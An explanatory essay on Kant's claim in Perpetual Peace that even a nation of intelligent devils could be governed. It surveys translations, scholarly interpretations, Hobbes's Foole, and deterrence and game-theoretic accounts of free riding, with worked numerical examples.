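# Kant's claim that even a nation of intelligent devils could be governed

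## What did Kant claim about a nation of devils?

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), the Prussian philosopher best known for the *Critique of Pure Reason*, published the political essay *Zum ewigen Frieden* (in English, *Perpetual Peace* or *Toward Perpetual Peace*) in 1795. The essay is about how states could end war for good. In it, Kant also claims that the problem of setting up a state can be solved even for a nation of devils, provided they have understanding. A devil here is a rational being that acts only from self-interest and would secretly exempt itself from laws it wants others to keep. Kant thinks such beings could live together under law and outwardly behave just as decent people would.

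Kant argued that good order depends on well-designed laws and on subjects with enough sense to see how those laws affect them, contrary to the common belief that it depends on good people.

### Nature's guarantee of peace

Kant laid the essay out as a mock treaty. He took the title from a Dutch innkeeper's sign, which showed the words over a picture of a graveyard. Six "preliminary articles" forbid practices that lead to war, such as signing a peace with a secret reservation about the next one. Three "definitive articles" then set out what people would have to build: a republican constitution in every state, a federation of free states, and a right of foreigners to hospitality. Supplements and appendices follow. The devils appear in the First Supplement, on the guarantee of perpetual peace. (The first edition has only the plain heading *Zusatz*, "supplement", because Kant added the second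 one later.)

Kant says that nature, which he calls a great artist, guarantees this treaty by using people's discord to bring about harmony among them against their will. Some of his supporting detail now reads oddly. He marvels at the driftwood that reaches treeless Arctic coasts, and he credits war with driving people into every habitable region and then forcing them into more or less lawful relations. People have a duty to make peace but mostly fail to do it, and Kant asks what could bring them to do it anyway without taking away their freedom.

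Kant describes nature's guarantee of peace in three kinds of relation. Inside a state, discord at home or a threatening neighbour pushes a people to submit to public laws. Between states, differences of language and religion keep nations from merging into one despotic empire. Across the world, trade draws nations together, since the spirit of commerce cannot coexist with war. When Kant writes that nature "wills" something, he means that it happens whether people like it or not. He thinks the guarantee is not good enough to predict peace, but good enough to make working for peace sensible and therefore a duty.

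The devils belong to the part about life inside a state, where their job is to answer an objection to republics.

### Angels, and what Kant means by a republic

Kant's "republic" means more than a country without a king. *Toward Perpetual Peace*, a modern English translation, gives its principles as the freedom of a society's members as human beings, the dependence of all on a single common legislation, and their equality as citizens. In practice he looks for a separation of powers, so whoever makes the laws must not also carry them out. Kant calls a government despotic when the same ruler does both, because the ruler then treats his private will as the public will.

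The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* points out that even a monarchy can count as republican if the monarch legislates in the name of the people's will and ministers enforce the laws, though Kant thought an elected legislature was the best arrangement. Direct democracy is not republican, because "all" make and carry out decisions together, if need be against someone who disagrees, so "all" does not include everyone. The nearest modern phrase for Kant's republican government is probably "representative government under the rule of law". Kant wanted it for its own sake, as the only constitution that fully fits human rights, and he also expected it to favour peace, because citizens who must fight a war and pay for it will think hard before agreeing to one.

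Kant concedes that a republican constitution is the hardest to set up and even harder to keep. Many people therefore say, he reports, that it would need a state of angels, since human beings are too selfish for anything so sublime. Mary Campbell Smith's translation, *Perpetual Peace* (1903), adds a footnote here citing Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who had written that a nation of gods might govern itself democratically but that so perfect a government does not suit men. The parallel is loose, because Rousseau was writing about democracy, but it does show that the objection was already familiar.

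Kant replies that a state can use this selfishness. The general will, meaning the common will that reason would give a people, commands reverence but has no power in practice, whereas selfish inclinations have plenty. A well-organised state sets these inclinations against each other, so that each blocks or cancels the damage another would do. To take an example that is not Kant's, two merchants who would both gladly cheat each have good reason to want a court that punishes the other, and once the court exists it has authority over both. Kant writes that the result is as if the destructive forces were not there, and a man who is not morally good is still "forced to be a good citizen".

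### The sentence and its translations

Kant then says, in a famous line, that the problem of setting up a state ("Das Problem der Staatserrichtung") is soluble "selbst für ein Volk von Teufeln (wenn sie nur Verstand haben)". This literally means "even for a people of devils (if only they have understanding)".

English translations differ on both key nouns. The modern translation has a "nation of devils" who "possess understanding", while Campbell Smith has a "race of devils" with "intelligence". The Constitution Society's online version, *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, also has a "race", "if only they are intelligent". In his plain-English *Toward Perpetual Peace* (2010), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett requires only that the race of devils "can think". Ileana Beade (2017) uses a "people" with "the power of understanding".

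"Race" is the weakest of these translations of *Volk* for a reader today, because it suggests a species. A few lines earlier, Kant uses *Volk* for any ordinary people that has to form a state under pressure from its neighbours. The devils are likewise a population that needs a government, and they are devils because of how they are disposed to behave.

*Verstand* is harder to interpret. In Kant's theoretical philosophy it names the faculty of concepts, which he distinguishes from reason. Scholars disagree about whether a being with that faculty alone could be evil; *Would devils be devils with theoretical reason alone under a Kantian account?* argues that it could not. But in the next clause Kant calls the devils rational beings, so the technical sense fits poorly here. In everyday German, *Verstand haben* means something like having one's wits about one. *Kants Volk von Teufeln und sein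 Staat* takes it that way, as the ability to act prudentially. On this reading, Kant requires the devils to be able to see which means serve their ends.

English translators have Kant call the problem difficult, using "hard as it may sound" or similar wording. But his adjective is *hart*, and he had just used *schwer*, the usual word for difficult, so he may well mean that the claim sounds harsh. His word *für* ("for") also leaves open whether the devils solve the problem themselves or somebody solves it on their behalf.

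The objection was also that a republic would need angels, while Kant's sentence about devils is only about setting up a state. He had been gloomier in 1784, when he wrote that man is an animal that needs a master. Beade argues that he was addressing a different problem in 1795, rather than growing more optimistic. In 1784 he was asking whether people could ever actually attain the ideal republic, and in 1795 he was addressing the more general problem of establishing a state. If she is right, Kant claimed only that devils could have a working legal order, though perhaps not the perfect one.

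### The problem as Kant states it

Kant then describes a large number of rational beings who can survive together only under laws that bind everyone, though each would secretly like to make an exception for himself. The task is to arrange their constitution so that their opposing private dispositions hold one another in check, and they behave in public as if they had no such evil dispositions.

Social scientists now call the underlying situation a social dilemma, in which each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none do. Suppose ten households share a private road full of potholes. Each can put £100 into a repair fund, and every £100 spent on the road is worth £20 to each household. A household that pays gets only £20 of value from its own £100, so paying leaves it £80 worse off whatever the neighbours do. Yet if all ten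 pay, each gets £200 of improvement for £100, and if nobody pays, the road stays as it is. A household does best if it keeps its £100 while the other nine pay, because it then gets £180 of improvement for nothing. That household is a free rider, one who benefits from others' cooperation without contributing.

Kant's devil is inclined to free-ride. He wants the road mended and a rule that everyone must pay for it, but he hopes nobody will notice when he doesn't pay. The word "secretly" matters because a devil who openly claimed an exemption would invite all the others to do the same. A £90 fine would make paying cheaper than defaulting, as long as somebody reliably caught the defaulters. Kant's test of success, though, is public conduct. His formula does not mention what the devils do where nobody can see them, which is a harder matter.

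Kant writes that the problem "must" have a solution because solving it requires only knowledge of the "mechanism of nature", not the moral improvement of human beings. This mechanism is the way people's inclinations act on one another, and a constitution can use it to direct their hostility so that they compel each other to submit to coercive laws. His argument falls short of a proof because it turns an ethical problem into something like an engineering problem, and many engineering problems have no solution.

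Kant offers some evidence for this. He says that existing states, though badly organised, already come close in their outward conduct to what the idea of right prescribes, and that inner morality is certainly not the cause. The translation matters here. *Of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace* has states approaching right "in their foreign relations", and Bennett's translation is similar. The German is *im äußeren Verhalten*, "in outward conduct", which fits the topic of order inside a state far better. This reading also avoids a contradiction, since Kant complains earlier in the essay that human depravity is openly visible in the dealings between nations, while government hides it fairly well within each state.

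Even on the better reading, the evidence is weak. Actual populations are mixed, and some people obey the law because they think they should. Kant is sure that their morality does not produce the order, but he gives no way to check this.

### Good citizens who are not good people

The argument depends on the distinction Kant draws throughout his moral philosophy between legality and morality. An act has legality if it agrees with the law, whatever the motive behind it. Morality also requires that the person act from duty. A good will is the disposition to do what is right because it is right. Kant's example of someone acting rightly without this motive, from the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), is a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, so that even a child can safely buy from him. If he does it because a reputation for honesty is good for trade, he acts as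 duty requires, but his action has no moral worth.

Kant holds that law governs outward acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that right concerns acts independently of the agent's motive, while virtue concerns the proper motive. A court can make a shopkeeper charge a fair price, for example, but it can't make him do so out of respect for duty. So when Kant says that the devils could be good citizens, he means that they could obey the law completely, which is all the state is entitled to enforce, without any moral motive.

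Kant argued that people owe it to one another to leave the lawless "state of nature" and form a state, since only a common public law can secure everyone's equal freedom. Thomas Hobbes and John Locke argued instead that people should leave it because each of them gains by doing so. Kant's claim about the devils is not his reason for having a state. He meant that self-interest could lead even beings who know nothing of this obligation to form the state that duty requires.

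Nor does Kant think that morality has no role. In a parenthesis just after the passage on devils, he says that a people's good moral education can be expected to come from a good constitution, rather than the constitution from good morals, as moralists usually assume. He does not explain how this happens, and none of the argument about devils depends on it. But it explains why he is not embarrassed to build a state out of selfishness, since better people may grow up under the legal order once it is in place.

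That leaves it unclear whether good will is entirely unnecessary. Later in the same essay, Kant admits that knowledge of nature's mechanism is an uncertain guide to lasting peace. He adds that only a "moral politician", his name for a ruler who fits political prudence to the demands of right, could think of a truly republican constitution. If so, even a nation of devils would need someone morally better than a devil to conceive such a constitution.

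The other open question is what intelligence contributes, which Kant addresses only in a five-word parenthesis. A devil needs understanding to see that he would be worse off without laws and that the penalty for an offence will outweigh the gain. He could use the same ability to notice when nobody is checking the repair fund. Kant states the minimum understanding his devils need but does not consider what happens when they have much more.

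## What kind of beings are the devils?

Kant says very little about the devils, and scholars have filled in the rest differently. The differences matter because a constitution that works on one kind of devil may have no effect on another.

### Devils with understanding and nothing else

William Clohesy (1995), in *A Constitution for a Race of Devils*, took Kant's parenthesis about understanding literally. His devils have theoretical reason, the ability to work out what causes what, but lack practical reason, through which, for Kant, a being knows what it ought to do. They therefore can't produce a constitution themselves, and a "wise and extraordinarily patient lawgiver" has to do it for them, working from principles of practical reason. Clohesy took Kant's ambiguous *für* ("for") to mean that somebody else solves the problem for the devils. The devils then obey because they can calculate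 that this legal order serves them better than any other.

Clohesy had a good reason for wanting this result. If devils could found a state by calculation alone, law would seem to get its authority from self-interest, and many Kant scholars deny that Kant believed this. With Clohesy's lawgiver, the law's authority remains moral, and self-interest explains only why the devils obey.

The Brazilian philosopher Gehad Marcon Bark replies to him in *Would devils be devils with theoretical reason alone under a Kantian account?* His simplest point is that Kant states only what the devils need for the solution to work, and their minds may contain more than that. A musician must read a score and know her instrument to play a sonata, but it doesn't follow that she can do nothing else.

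Bark also argues that Clohesy's devils would not be evil. Kant observed in the *Groundwork* that a doctor and a poisoner need the same kind of knowledge but differ in what they want to achieve. A being with only theoretical reason could never question its aims, because nature would fix them and its intelligence would only find the means. By contrast, Kant thinks inclinations affect people without forcing them, and a person acts on an inclination only by adopting it as his reason for acting. His actions are therefore his own, and others can hold him to account for them. Clohesy's devil does not adopt its inclinations in this way, and Bark compares it to an animal or a machine. In looking after itself at everyone else's expense, it would be following instinct, which Kant called the voice of God that all animals must obey.

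Clohesy also wrote that the devils are capable of moral thought but have renounced its impartiality. That description fits Kant's text better. In the *Groundwork*, someone who makes an exception of himself still recognises the law, and Kant applies the same idea to the devils.

So Bark reads the text better, but accountability matters less to the constitution than he suggests. A fine deters a calculating animal as well as a wicked man, provided that both expect it. Bark objects that Clohesy's devils would stop obeying at the slightest prospect of impunity, but his own devils also always act from self-interest, so they have the same weakness. If anything, his are harder to govern, because a devil who understands morality can feign remorse in court and guess what honest people will fail to suspect.

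### Devils as an assumption

Otfried Höffe (1992) avoids much of this argument by treating the devils, as Beade explains it, purely as a methodological device. On his view, a theory of the state should not presuppose that people are altruistic, so it assumes that they are selfish, without implying anything about what they are really like. Similarly, an auditor designing a bank's controls assumes that any clerk might steal, without accusing anyone. Höffe's devil lets prudence alone guide his dealings with others. He cooperates where both sides gain and otherwise lies without hesitation.

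Höffe adds that naturally altruistic people would not need a state. But Bark (2025) points out in *Evil, yet righteous* that Kant, in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), holds that even well-disposed and law-abiding people need public laws and judges, because otherwise each follows his own view of what is right. Two honest neighbours, for example, can disagree about where a boundary runs. Kant uses the devils to ask a different question, whether a state has to rely on its subjects' virtue.

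Bark makes the devils fiercer than Höffe does. Bark's devils would enslave and kill one another for the greatest personal benefit, and would never leave the lawless state of nature unless somebody compelled them. He even suggests that Kant's point may be that devils would fail to organise themselves. This seems to go too far, because Kant says that these beings need universal laws for their preservation, and they are intelligent enough to see this. A devil who preferred general barbarism would be mistaken about his own interests. He should prefer a country in which the law binds everyone but him. But wanting such a country is very different from being able to set one up, and Bark's reading usefully corrects Höffe on that point.

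### Can a devil be just?

A devil who pays his rent only because he fears the bailiffs is a good citizen in Kant's sense. Bark goes further and calls him righteous. Under Kant's universal principle of right, an action is right if it is compatible with the freedom of all under a law that applies to everyone alike. The landlord gets his money and remains free to use it as he likes, so the payment is right by this standard. Kant says that a man leaves others free as long as his outward actions do not interfere with them, even if he would like to interfere.

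Kant's lectures on ethics distinguish principles for judging an action from principles that move someone to perform it. The principle of right is only for judging. Obeying the law makes a devil just only if the law itself is right, so a devil who informs on his neighbours because a despot orders it is obedient but not just.

Katrin Flikschuh (2000) and Bernd Ludwig (2002) give the devils a smaller role. They hold that people may obey legal duties from any motive, and Flikschuh adds that this is a fact about enforcement and does not show that justice is based on self-interest. If the bailiffs went on strike, a devil would no longer have a selfish reason to pay his rent, but he would still owe it. His debt therefore can't come from self-interest.

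In *The Moral Foundation of Right* (2024), Paul Guyer argues that the obligation comes from morality. For Kant, all practical reasoning is either prudence, which aims at happiness, or morality. Kant denied that the state exists to make its members happy, so the ground of law has to be moral. That ground is each person's freedom to set his own ends, and right is the part of morality that others may enforce by coercion. Several recent commentators deny that right belongs to morality in this straightforward way, but Guyer replies that Kant made the *Doctrine of Right* the first half of a book called *The Metaphysics of Morals*.

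Bark accepts that self-interest does not ground the law. He claims only that the example of the devils shows that motives have no place in the standard of right. That seems correct, but Kant's principle applies to actions, and showing that a devil acts rightly does not show that he is righteous. As Guyer notes, people who call someone just may mean more than that he keeps the enforceable laws. The tenant who would stop paying on the first day of the strike has acted rightly every month so far, but it is hard to call him just on that basis.

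Under the second half of Kant's formula, an action is right if its maxim, the rule the person is acting on, can coexist with everyone's freedom. Bark argues that a maxim built on fear can be harmless to others. But the devil's full maxim is presumably to pay whenever not paying would leave him worse off, and that rule would let him cheat the landlord during a strike. His payments would probably fail this second test, though they are still right because they pass the first.

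Flikschuh and Ludwig do not challenge the idea that self-interest can at least produce obedience. *Kants Volk von Teufeln und sein Staat* doubts even this, arguing that Kant's own account of coercion presupposes a community in which most members accept the law voluntarily. Whether selfish beings would obey depends on their other characteristics.

### What Kant's wording requires

In stating the problem, Kant assumes four things about the devils. They need general laws for their own preservation, they can foresee consequences, their private aims conflict, and each would secretly exempt himself from the laws. If any of these is missing, the constitution either fails or is unnecessary.

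As Bark observes, the need for preservation implies that the devils deal with one another and that each can endanger the rest. But a devil might not fear for his survival, either because he is too strong for the others to hurt or because he is a duellist who would rather die than let an insult pass. The duellist has no reason to want a law against duelling, since it protects him only from risks he does not mind, and he does not fear execution. Kant held that a threat works on human beings only by giving them a motive, and that a man under torture can still refuse, perhaps to protect a relative. The law may still influence the duellist if he cares about something else that a court can take, such as his estate. So Kant's condition is probably stricter than necessary. The devils must value something, most obviously their lives, that the law can both protect and take away.

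The devils' understanding gives them foresight. Herta Nagl-Docekal's *Klugheit* (2025) treats prudence, the rational calculation of self-interest, as a key concept of Kant's political philosophy, and the devils need it in addition to mere skill. A skilled burglar can open a lock, but he needs prudence to judge whether the silver is worth five years in prison. A devil with skill alone would break in while the watchman looked on, and no penalty would deter him. The devils also seem to need self-control, though Kant does not mention it, since a drinker may know exactly how the next bottle will harm him and open it anyway.

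A constitution can use the devils' conflicting aims to keep them in check. A customs officer who keeps part of every fine wants to catch smugglers, and the smugglers want to get past him. If they offer him a share of the cargo instead, he lets the cart through, and the check is gone because he and the smugglers now want the same thing. This is collusion, cooperation among some agents at the expense of those the rules protect. Conflict can also be missing because the devils have nothing to do with one another. In Bark's example, Robinson Crusoe did nothing of legal significance on his island until he met Friday.

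Kant's devils each want to exempt themselves from the law in secret. Devils with no wish for exemptions would need rules but hardly any police, just as drivers who have agreed on a side of the road gain nothing by quietly using the other. Devils who exempted themselves openly would be a worse problem for the law than ordinary criminals. If a baron posts soldiers on the highway and collects tolls in daylight, exposing him achieves nothing. Kant's devil needs the others to believe that he keeps the rules, so the threat of exposure gives them some power over him.

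### Selfish devils and spiteful ones

All these devils want things for themselves. The devils of folklore also want other people to suffer, and they may accept a loss to make that happen.

In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Kant reserves the word "devilish" for a being whose motive is opposition to the moral law itself, and he denies that any human being is devilish. Ordinary human evil consists in putting self-love first and following the moral law only when the two do not conflict. An evil person of this kind may still tell the truth, for example, to spare himself the worry of keeping his lies consistent. By this standard, the devils of *Perpetual Peace* (1795) have the ordinary human kind of evil rather than the devilish kind, except that they never put the moral law first.

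But a person can be spiteful without rebelling against morality. Kant calls envy, ingratitude and spitefulness "diabolical vices" and traces them to people's habit of judging their own happiness by comparing it with others'. *Radical evil and diabolical vices in Kant* gives joy at other people's suffering as an example. *Kant on the Limits of Human Evil* defends Kant's denial that a human being could be devilish, and uses his account of the passions to explain evil that destroys the person who does it. Some real people are like this, so a constitution designed only for selfish devils would not account for them.

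Suppose a devil can burn down his neighbour's barn, worth £300, and that he enjoys each pound of the neighbour's loss half as much as he would enjoy a pound of his own. A selfish devil with nothing to gain from the fire wouldn't start it. For the spiteful devil the fire is worth £150, so a £90 fine would still leave him £60 ahead. A £160 fine would stop him. So would an order to compensate the neighbour in full, because he would then pay £300 and the neighbour would have lost nothing. Heavier penalties can therefore deter moderate spite, at least for property damage. But a court can't compensate a dead man. And a devil who would accept any loss to hurt his neighbour can't be deterred, so the other devils can only lock him up.

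Spite also weakens the wish to have laws at all. Two devils who each cared only about being ahead of the other would see no value in a court that saved each of them £200 a year, since neither would gain on his rival. For Kant's claim to hold, his devils must care more about their own safety than about their neighbour's ruin. His clause about preservation suggests that they do, but his parenthesis about understanding doesn't guarantee it, because a devil can foresee every consequence of the fire and still prefer it.

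In the same year as *Perpetual Peace*, Kant's contemporary Johann Benjamin Erhard described a more ambitious devil. In his essay, translated into English in Clarke and Rhode's *Johann Benjamin Erhard, 'Devil's Apology' (1795)* (2018), a perfectly wicked being wants to be the only free one and treats everything else as a means. He calls property sacred while he takes it, and he exploits other people's morality as a weakness. Two such beings can't both succeed, so Erhard concluded that they could live together only if one of them had absolute power over the rest. That master might even administer the law strictly, provided its first principle was that everyone else was subject to him. He could not accept others as his equals in rights and power.

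Erhard's devils could have a state, but it would be a despotism rather than a republic. Erhard thought that only an immortal being with complete theoretical knowledge could carry out such a plan, and that a human being would be foolish to try. Kant's devil settles for secretly exempting himself from the law, presumably because he has no prospect of ruling. Kant's formula therefore seems to depend on an unstated condition, that no devil can be so far ahead of the others that trying to rule them would be sensible.

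## How can law make obedience pay for a selfish being?

A devil with no prospect of ruling the others has good reason to want laws, but that does not give him a reason to obey them. Thomas Hobbes discussed this problem nearly 150 years before Kant, in the chapter "Of Other Laws of Nature" of *Leviathan* (1651).

### Hobbes's Foole

Hobbes held that people escape a general war by making covenants, agreements in which each gives up some freedom on condition that the others do too. He introduces a character called the Foole, who accepts that covenants exist and that people call it unjust to break them, but asks why he should keep one when breaking it would serve him better. The Foole argues that each man has to look after his own survival and contentment, so it can't be against reason to do whatever furthers them. His most extreme case is a breach that wins a kingdom, because afterwards nobody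 would be able to punish the man who broke the covenant.

In reply, Hobbes considers only covenants in which the other party has already done his share, or which some power can enforce. Take a mason who has accepted payment in advance for a wall. Hobbes would say that cheating is a bad plan even if it turns out well, because a man should judge a plan by what he could foresee. Nobody can survive a general war alone, so everyone needs confederates, and they will not keep a man who thinks it reasonable to deceive them. They might keep him by mistake, but he can't count on that. A rebel can't reasonably expect to win the kingdom either, and if he does, he teaches others to do the same to him.

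Hobbes's answer works only if others discover the cheating. According to *Leviathan*, cheats "declare" their principles by breaking their word, but a sensible mason would blame the weather instead. *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim* (2015) reports that the reply has left many commentators unconvinced. Hobbes also seems wrong that nobody can count on other people's mistakes, since swindlers regularly do.

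Besides the loss of confederates, Hobbes wants a coercive power that threatens covenant-breakers with a punishment "greater than the benefit they expect by the breach". Kant's devils need a similar power, although Kant himself had other answers to the Foole.

### Kant's two answers to the free rider

Piper (2012), in *Kant's Two Solutions to the Free Rider Problem*, objects to Hobbes that a rational Foole will break the rules secretly. The danger to a legal order comes from the hypocrite who upholds it in public and cheats in private, much as Kant describes the devils. Piper finds two solutions to this problem in Kant's earlier works, though Kant did not have the modern concept of a free rider.

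One answer criticises the free rider's reasoning. It starts from Kant's remark in the *Groundwork* that people who break a duty still want everyone else to keep it, and make an exception only for themselves. A tax evader, for example, drives on roads that other people's taxes paid for. Piper argues that the evader is inconsistent, because he needs the rule to hold universally and also needs it not to hold for him. His only justification for the exception is that he feels this particular desire strongly at the moment.

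Kant's other answer is that people have a perfect duty to keep promises, one that allows no exceptions to suit their inclinations. His example is a man who borrows money and falsely promises to repay it. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, and he couldn't borrow money this way. Piper thinks this argument works against false promises but not against lying in general, although Kant believed it worked against both. If people lied habitually, others could still check what they heard or infer the truth from the lie. But if people never did what they promised, promises would raise no expectations for a cheat to exploit.

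Neither answer gives a devil a motive to obey. He proposes only to borrow on false promises himself while most people repay their debts, and one more default will hardly destroy the practice of lending. It is also hard to see a contradiction in what he wants, since everyone else could obey while he did not. In the passage Piper discusses, Kant concedes something like this when he writes that there is actually no contradiction, only inclination resisting reason.

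Piper admits that free riders "do not mind looking ridiculous, as long as they get what they want". The duty to keep promises doesn't solve this problem either, because in Piper's view only someone who can criticise his own excuses can see why a promise matters. Kant's answers may well explain what is wrong with free riding, but to stop a devil from doing it, a state has to change what he gains by it.

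### The price of cheating

Economists study the problem with the public goods game. Each player receives some tokens (the endowment) and decides how many to put into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. Each player's payoff is therefore:

payoff = endowment − contribution + (multiplier × total contributions) ÷ number of players

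A public goods game is a social dilemma when the multiplier is greater than 1 but smaller than the number of players. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested AI language models on a version with seven players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. We can use the same figures to calculate how large a penalty must be to make a selfish player contribute.

If all seven players contribute all 20 of their tokens, the pot of 140 is multiplied by 1.6 to 224, and each player gets 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player withholds his 20 tokens while the other six contribute everything, the pot of 120 grows to 192, and each share is about 27.4. The free rider also keeps his 20, so he ends with 47.4, which is 15.4 more than if he had contributed. He gains the same 15.4 by withholding whatever the others do, because he gets back only 1.6 ÷ 7,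 or about 0.23, of each token he contributes.

A fine can reverse this. A player who cares only about his average winnings will contribute if:

chance of detection × fine > 15.4

If the court always catches free riders, a fine of 16 tokens is enough. If it catches half of them, the fine has to be above 31, and if it catches one in ten, above 154.

Jeremy Bentham (1789), in *Of the Proportion Between Punishments and Offences*, wrote that a punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence, and must grow as it becomes less certain or more distant. For habitual crimes such as counterfeiting, he wanted it to outweigh the profit of earlier undetected offences too. By the same arithmetic, if the court detects one offence in ten, an offender commits ten on average for each fine he pays, so the fine has to cancel ten gains of 15.4.

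Bentham expected the objection that people moved by passion do not calculate. He replied that everyone calculates, some more exactly than others, and that even most madmen fear the straitjacket. The claim that everyone calculates is doubtful as psychology, but Kant's devils do calculate, so Bentham's theory ought to fit them better than it fits people.

Gary Becker put the theory into formal economic terms in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). As Polinsky and Shavell explain in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005), he also treated the chance of detection as something the state chooses, since it depends on how much the state spends on finding offenders. This suggests that a state could govern devils cheaply by employing hardly any police and setting enormous fines.

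However, Polinsky and Shavell point out that a fine can't exceed what the offender owns. The free rider in the example ends the round with 47.4 tokens. If the court could take all of them and nothing else, it would have to catch him about one time in three (15.4 ÷ 47.4) to deter him. With a lower chance of detection, no fine he could pay would be enough. Prison deters people without money, but the state has to pay for it.

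A fixed penalty also fails if there is no limit to what the offender might gain. Bentham illustrates this with Anglo-Saxon laws that put a price on each person's life, from 200 shillings for a peasant to 7,200 for the king. An heir could kill the king, take the throne and pay the fine to himself. The Foole's kingdom raises the same problem, since a higher fine would not deter a usurper who expected to win and then control the court.

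### Cooperation without a court

Hobbes's point that cheats lose their confederates does not depend on a court. Game theorists make it precise with the prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma for two players. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect (refuse to cooperate). If only one defects, he gets 3 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does.

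Now suppose that after each round there is some chance, *d*, of another. Each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on he always defects. A player who defects first gains 1 point in that round, because he gets 3 instead of 2. In every later round he loses 1 point, because he gets 1 instead of 2. The average number of later rounds is *d* ÷ (1 − *d*), so cooperating is at least as good as defecting if:

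*d* ÷ (1 − *d*) ≥ 1, and therefore *d* ≥ ½

If the chance of another round is one half, the players expect one more round on average, and a defector's loss equals the gain. If the chance is 0.8, they expect four more, so a defector gives up 4 points to gain 1. The same threat would work in the public goods game if the chance of another round were at least 0.56. A player there gains 15.4 tokens by withholding once but loses 12 in every later round because everyone else withholds too.

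Devils would be willing to carry out a threat to retaliate by defecting for ever. Once one player is going to do so, the other does best by defecting as well, so the retaliation needs no public spirit. But if each player expects the other to defect from the start, neither gains by cooperating. Tewolde and colleagues note that universal defection remains a stable outcome under every arrangement they study. Two devils could therefore understand all this and still never cooperate, because each is waiting for a sign that the other will. A public law might help them simply by leading each to expect the other's cooperation.

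The players must also not know which round will be the last. If they know it is the tenth, they have nothing to lose by defecting in that round. Nothing they do in the ninth can then affect the tenth, so they defect in the ninth too and, by the same reasoning, in every earlier round.

Secrecy weakens the threat as well. Two players can each work out from their own points what the other did, but people in a large town deal with strangers and rely on reports. Suppose only one defection in ten becomes known, and everyone shuns a known defector forever. The average loss from defecting is then a tenth of what it was. For the threat to still work, the players would have to expect at least ten more rounds instead of one, so the chance of another round would have to be at least 10/11, or about 0.91. A devil can also accuse his victim of cheating, and if people believe him, they will shun the victim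 instead.

Devils might do better to change the game. Tewolde and colleagues compare several cooperation mechanisms, which are changes to the rules of a social dilemma that give selfish players a reason to cooperate. The mechanism most like a law is a binding contract. Suppose two players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperating partner must give that partner 2 points. Each player then gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other does. Cooperating is therefore in a player's interest even if he expects the other to defect.

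A mediator can get selfish players to cooperate without any payments. He announces in advance that if both players let him decide for them, he will cooperate on behalf of both, and that if only one does, he will defect on that player's behalf. A player who decides for himself can then get at most 1 point, so both do best to let the mediator decide. But somebody still has to enforce the contract, and the players have to be sure that the mediator will do what he announced.

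### Who pays for punishment?

Catching and punishing offenders takes time and money, and everyone benefits from it, including those who did not help. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, a player could spend 1 token to take 3 tokens from another. The other players would have to spend 6 tokens between them to cancel a free rider's gain of 15.4. If the free rider then contributed in the next round, each of the other six would gain about 4.6 tokens, or 27 in total. The group would come out ahead, but a player who spent all 6 tokens himself would get back only 4.6 from that round, so he would much prefer somebody else to do the punishing.

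A second-order free rider benefits from the punishment of free riders but leaves the burden of punishing to others. He may always contribute his own full share. The example in *CoopEval* is a player who always cooperates, even with people who have cheated. This weakens the threat to cheats, because they can still find someone to cooperate with them. The group could punish people who fail to punish, but that is also a burden, and everyone would again prefer to leave it to others.

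Some punishments require no sacrifice from the punisher. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who expects his partner to defect does best by defecting himself, so defecting against a cheat both punishes the cheat and protects the player's own interests. But other people have to know why he defected, or they will take him for a cheat. When Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can last among changing partners, they therefore assume that players know both whether a partner defected in the past and whether the person he defected against deserved it.

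A state can instead pay people to punish offenders. Taxes fund the police, and a devil who evades his taxes faces a fine like any other offender, so the state can treat second-order free riding as ordinary free riding. Polinsky and Shavell explain why private enforcement is often not enough. The victim of a broken contract knows whom to sue, but people often can't identify who injured them. If the state rewarded anyone who found an offender, too many people might chase the same ones. Private enforcers would also struggle to recover the full value of something like a fingerprint database, and states usually don't want private citizens to use force. Public officials avoid these problems, although selfish officials may take bribes.

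### Must the court catch everyone?

Bark objects that calculating devils would stop obeying whenever they saw the slightest chance of escaping punishment. He thinks the first offence would probably set off others until no legal order was left. To prevent this, the law would have to work as reliably as a law of nature. The judge would need the knowledge and power of God, and would have to punish even the most trivial offences harshly. Bark concludes that Clohesy's patient lawgiver would look more like a sadistic despot.

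The claim that a devil will disobey at the slightest prospect of impunity is too strong. A devil with understanding weighs the gain from disobeying against the average penalty. If the fine is 160 tokens and nine in ten free riders escape it, the average penalty is 16 tokens. Free riding would gain him only 15.4, so he will contribute.

The chain reaction is a more serious worry. If the chance of detection is fixed, one devil's offence gives the others no new reason to offend, but a wave of offences can overload a court. Suppose the fine is 35 tokens and the court can try only one offender per round, chosen at random. A lone free rider is certain to lose 35 tokens. Two free riders lose 17.5 each on average, which is still more than they gain. With three, the average loss falls to 11.7, which is less than they gain. This court could keep order indefinitely while everyone obeyed, but lose control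 as soon as three players offended together. It needs enough spare capacity to handle such a wave, but it does not need to be omniscient.

Bark also has a point about harshness. If the police seldom catch thieves, deterring theft requires heavy penalties even for small thefts. But Bentham saw that a man who faces the same punishment for ten blows as for five can give the last five without further punishment. A burglar who already faces life in prison risks no extra punishment by killing a witness, and he may improve his chance of escape. The law has to keep the heaviest penalties for the worst crimes, so severity can't fully make up for poor detection.

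But deterrence theory does not aim to prevent every offence. In the simplest model that Polinsky and Shavell describe, the best fine equals the harm done, and anyone who gains more than that commits the offence and pays. One of their examples is taking food from a cabin in the wilderness, and a starving hiker could easily gain more from this than the owner loses. Kant could hardly accept this as an account of right, since paying a fine does not entitle anyone to take other people's property. But the model weakens Bark's objection, because a legal order can survive a low rate of offences as long as the rate does not rise.

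### Where intelligence enters

Kant's devils need understanding to follow this reasoning at all. Beyond that minimum, more intelligence could make them either easier or harder to govern.

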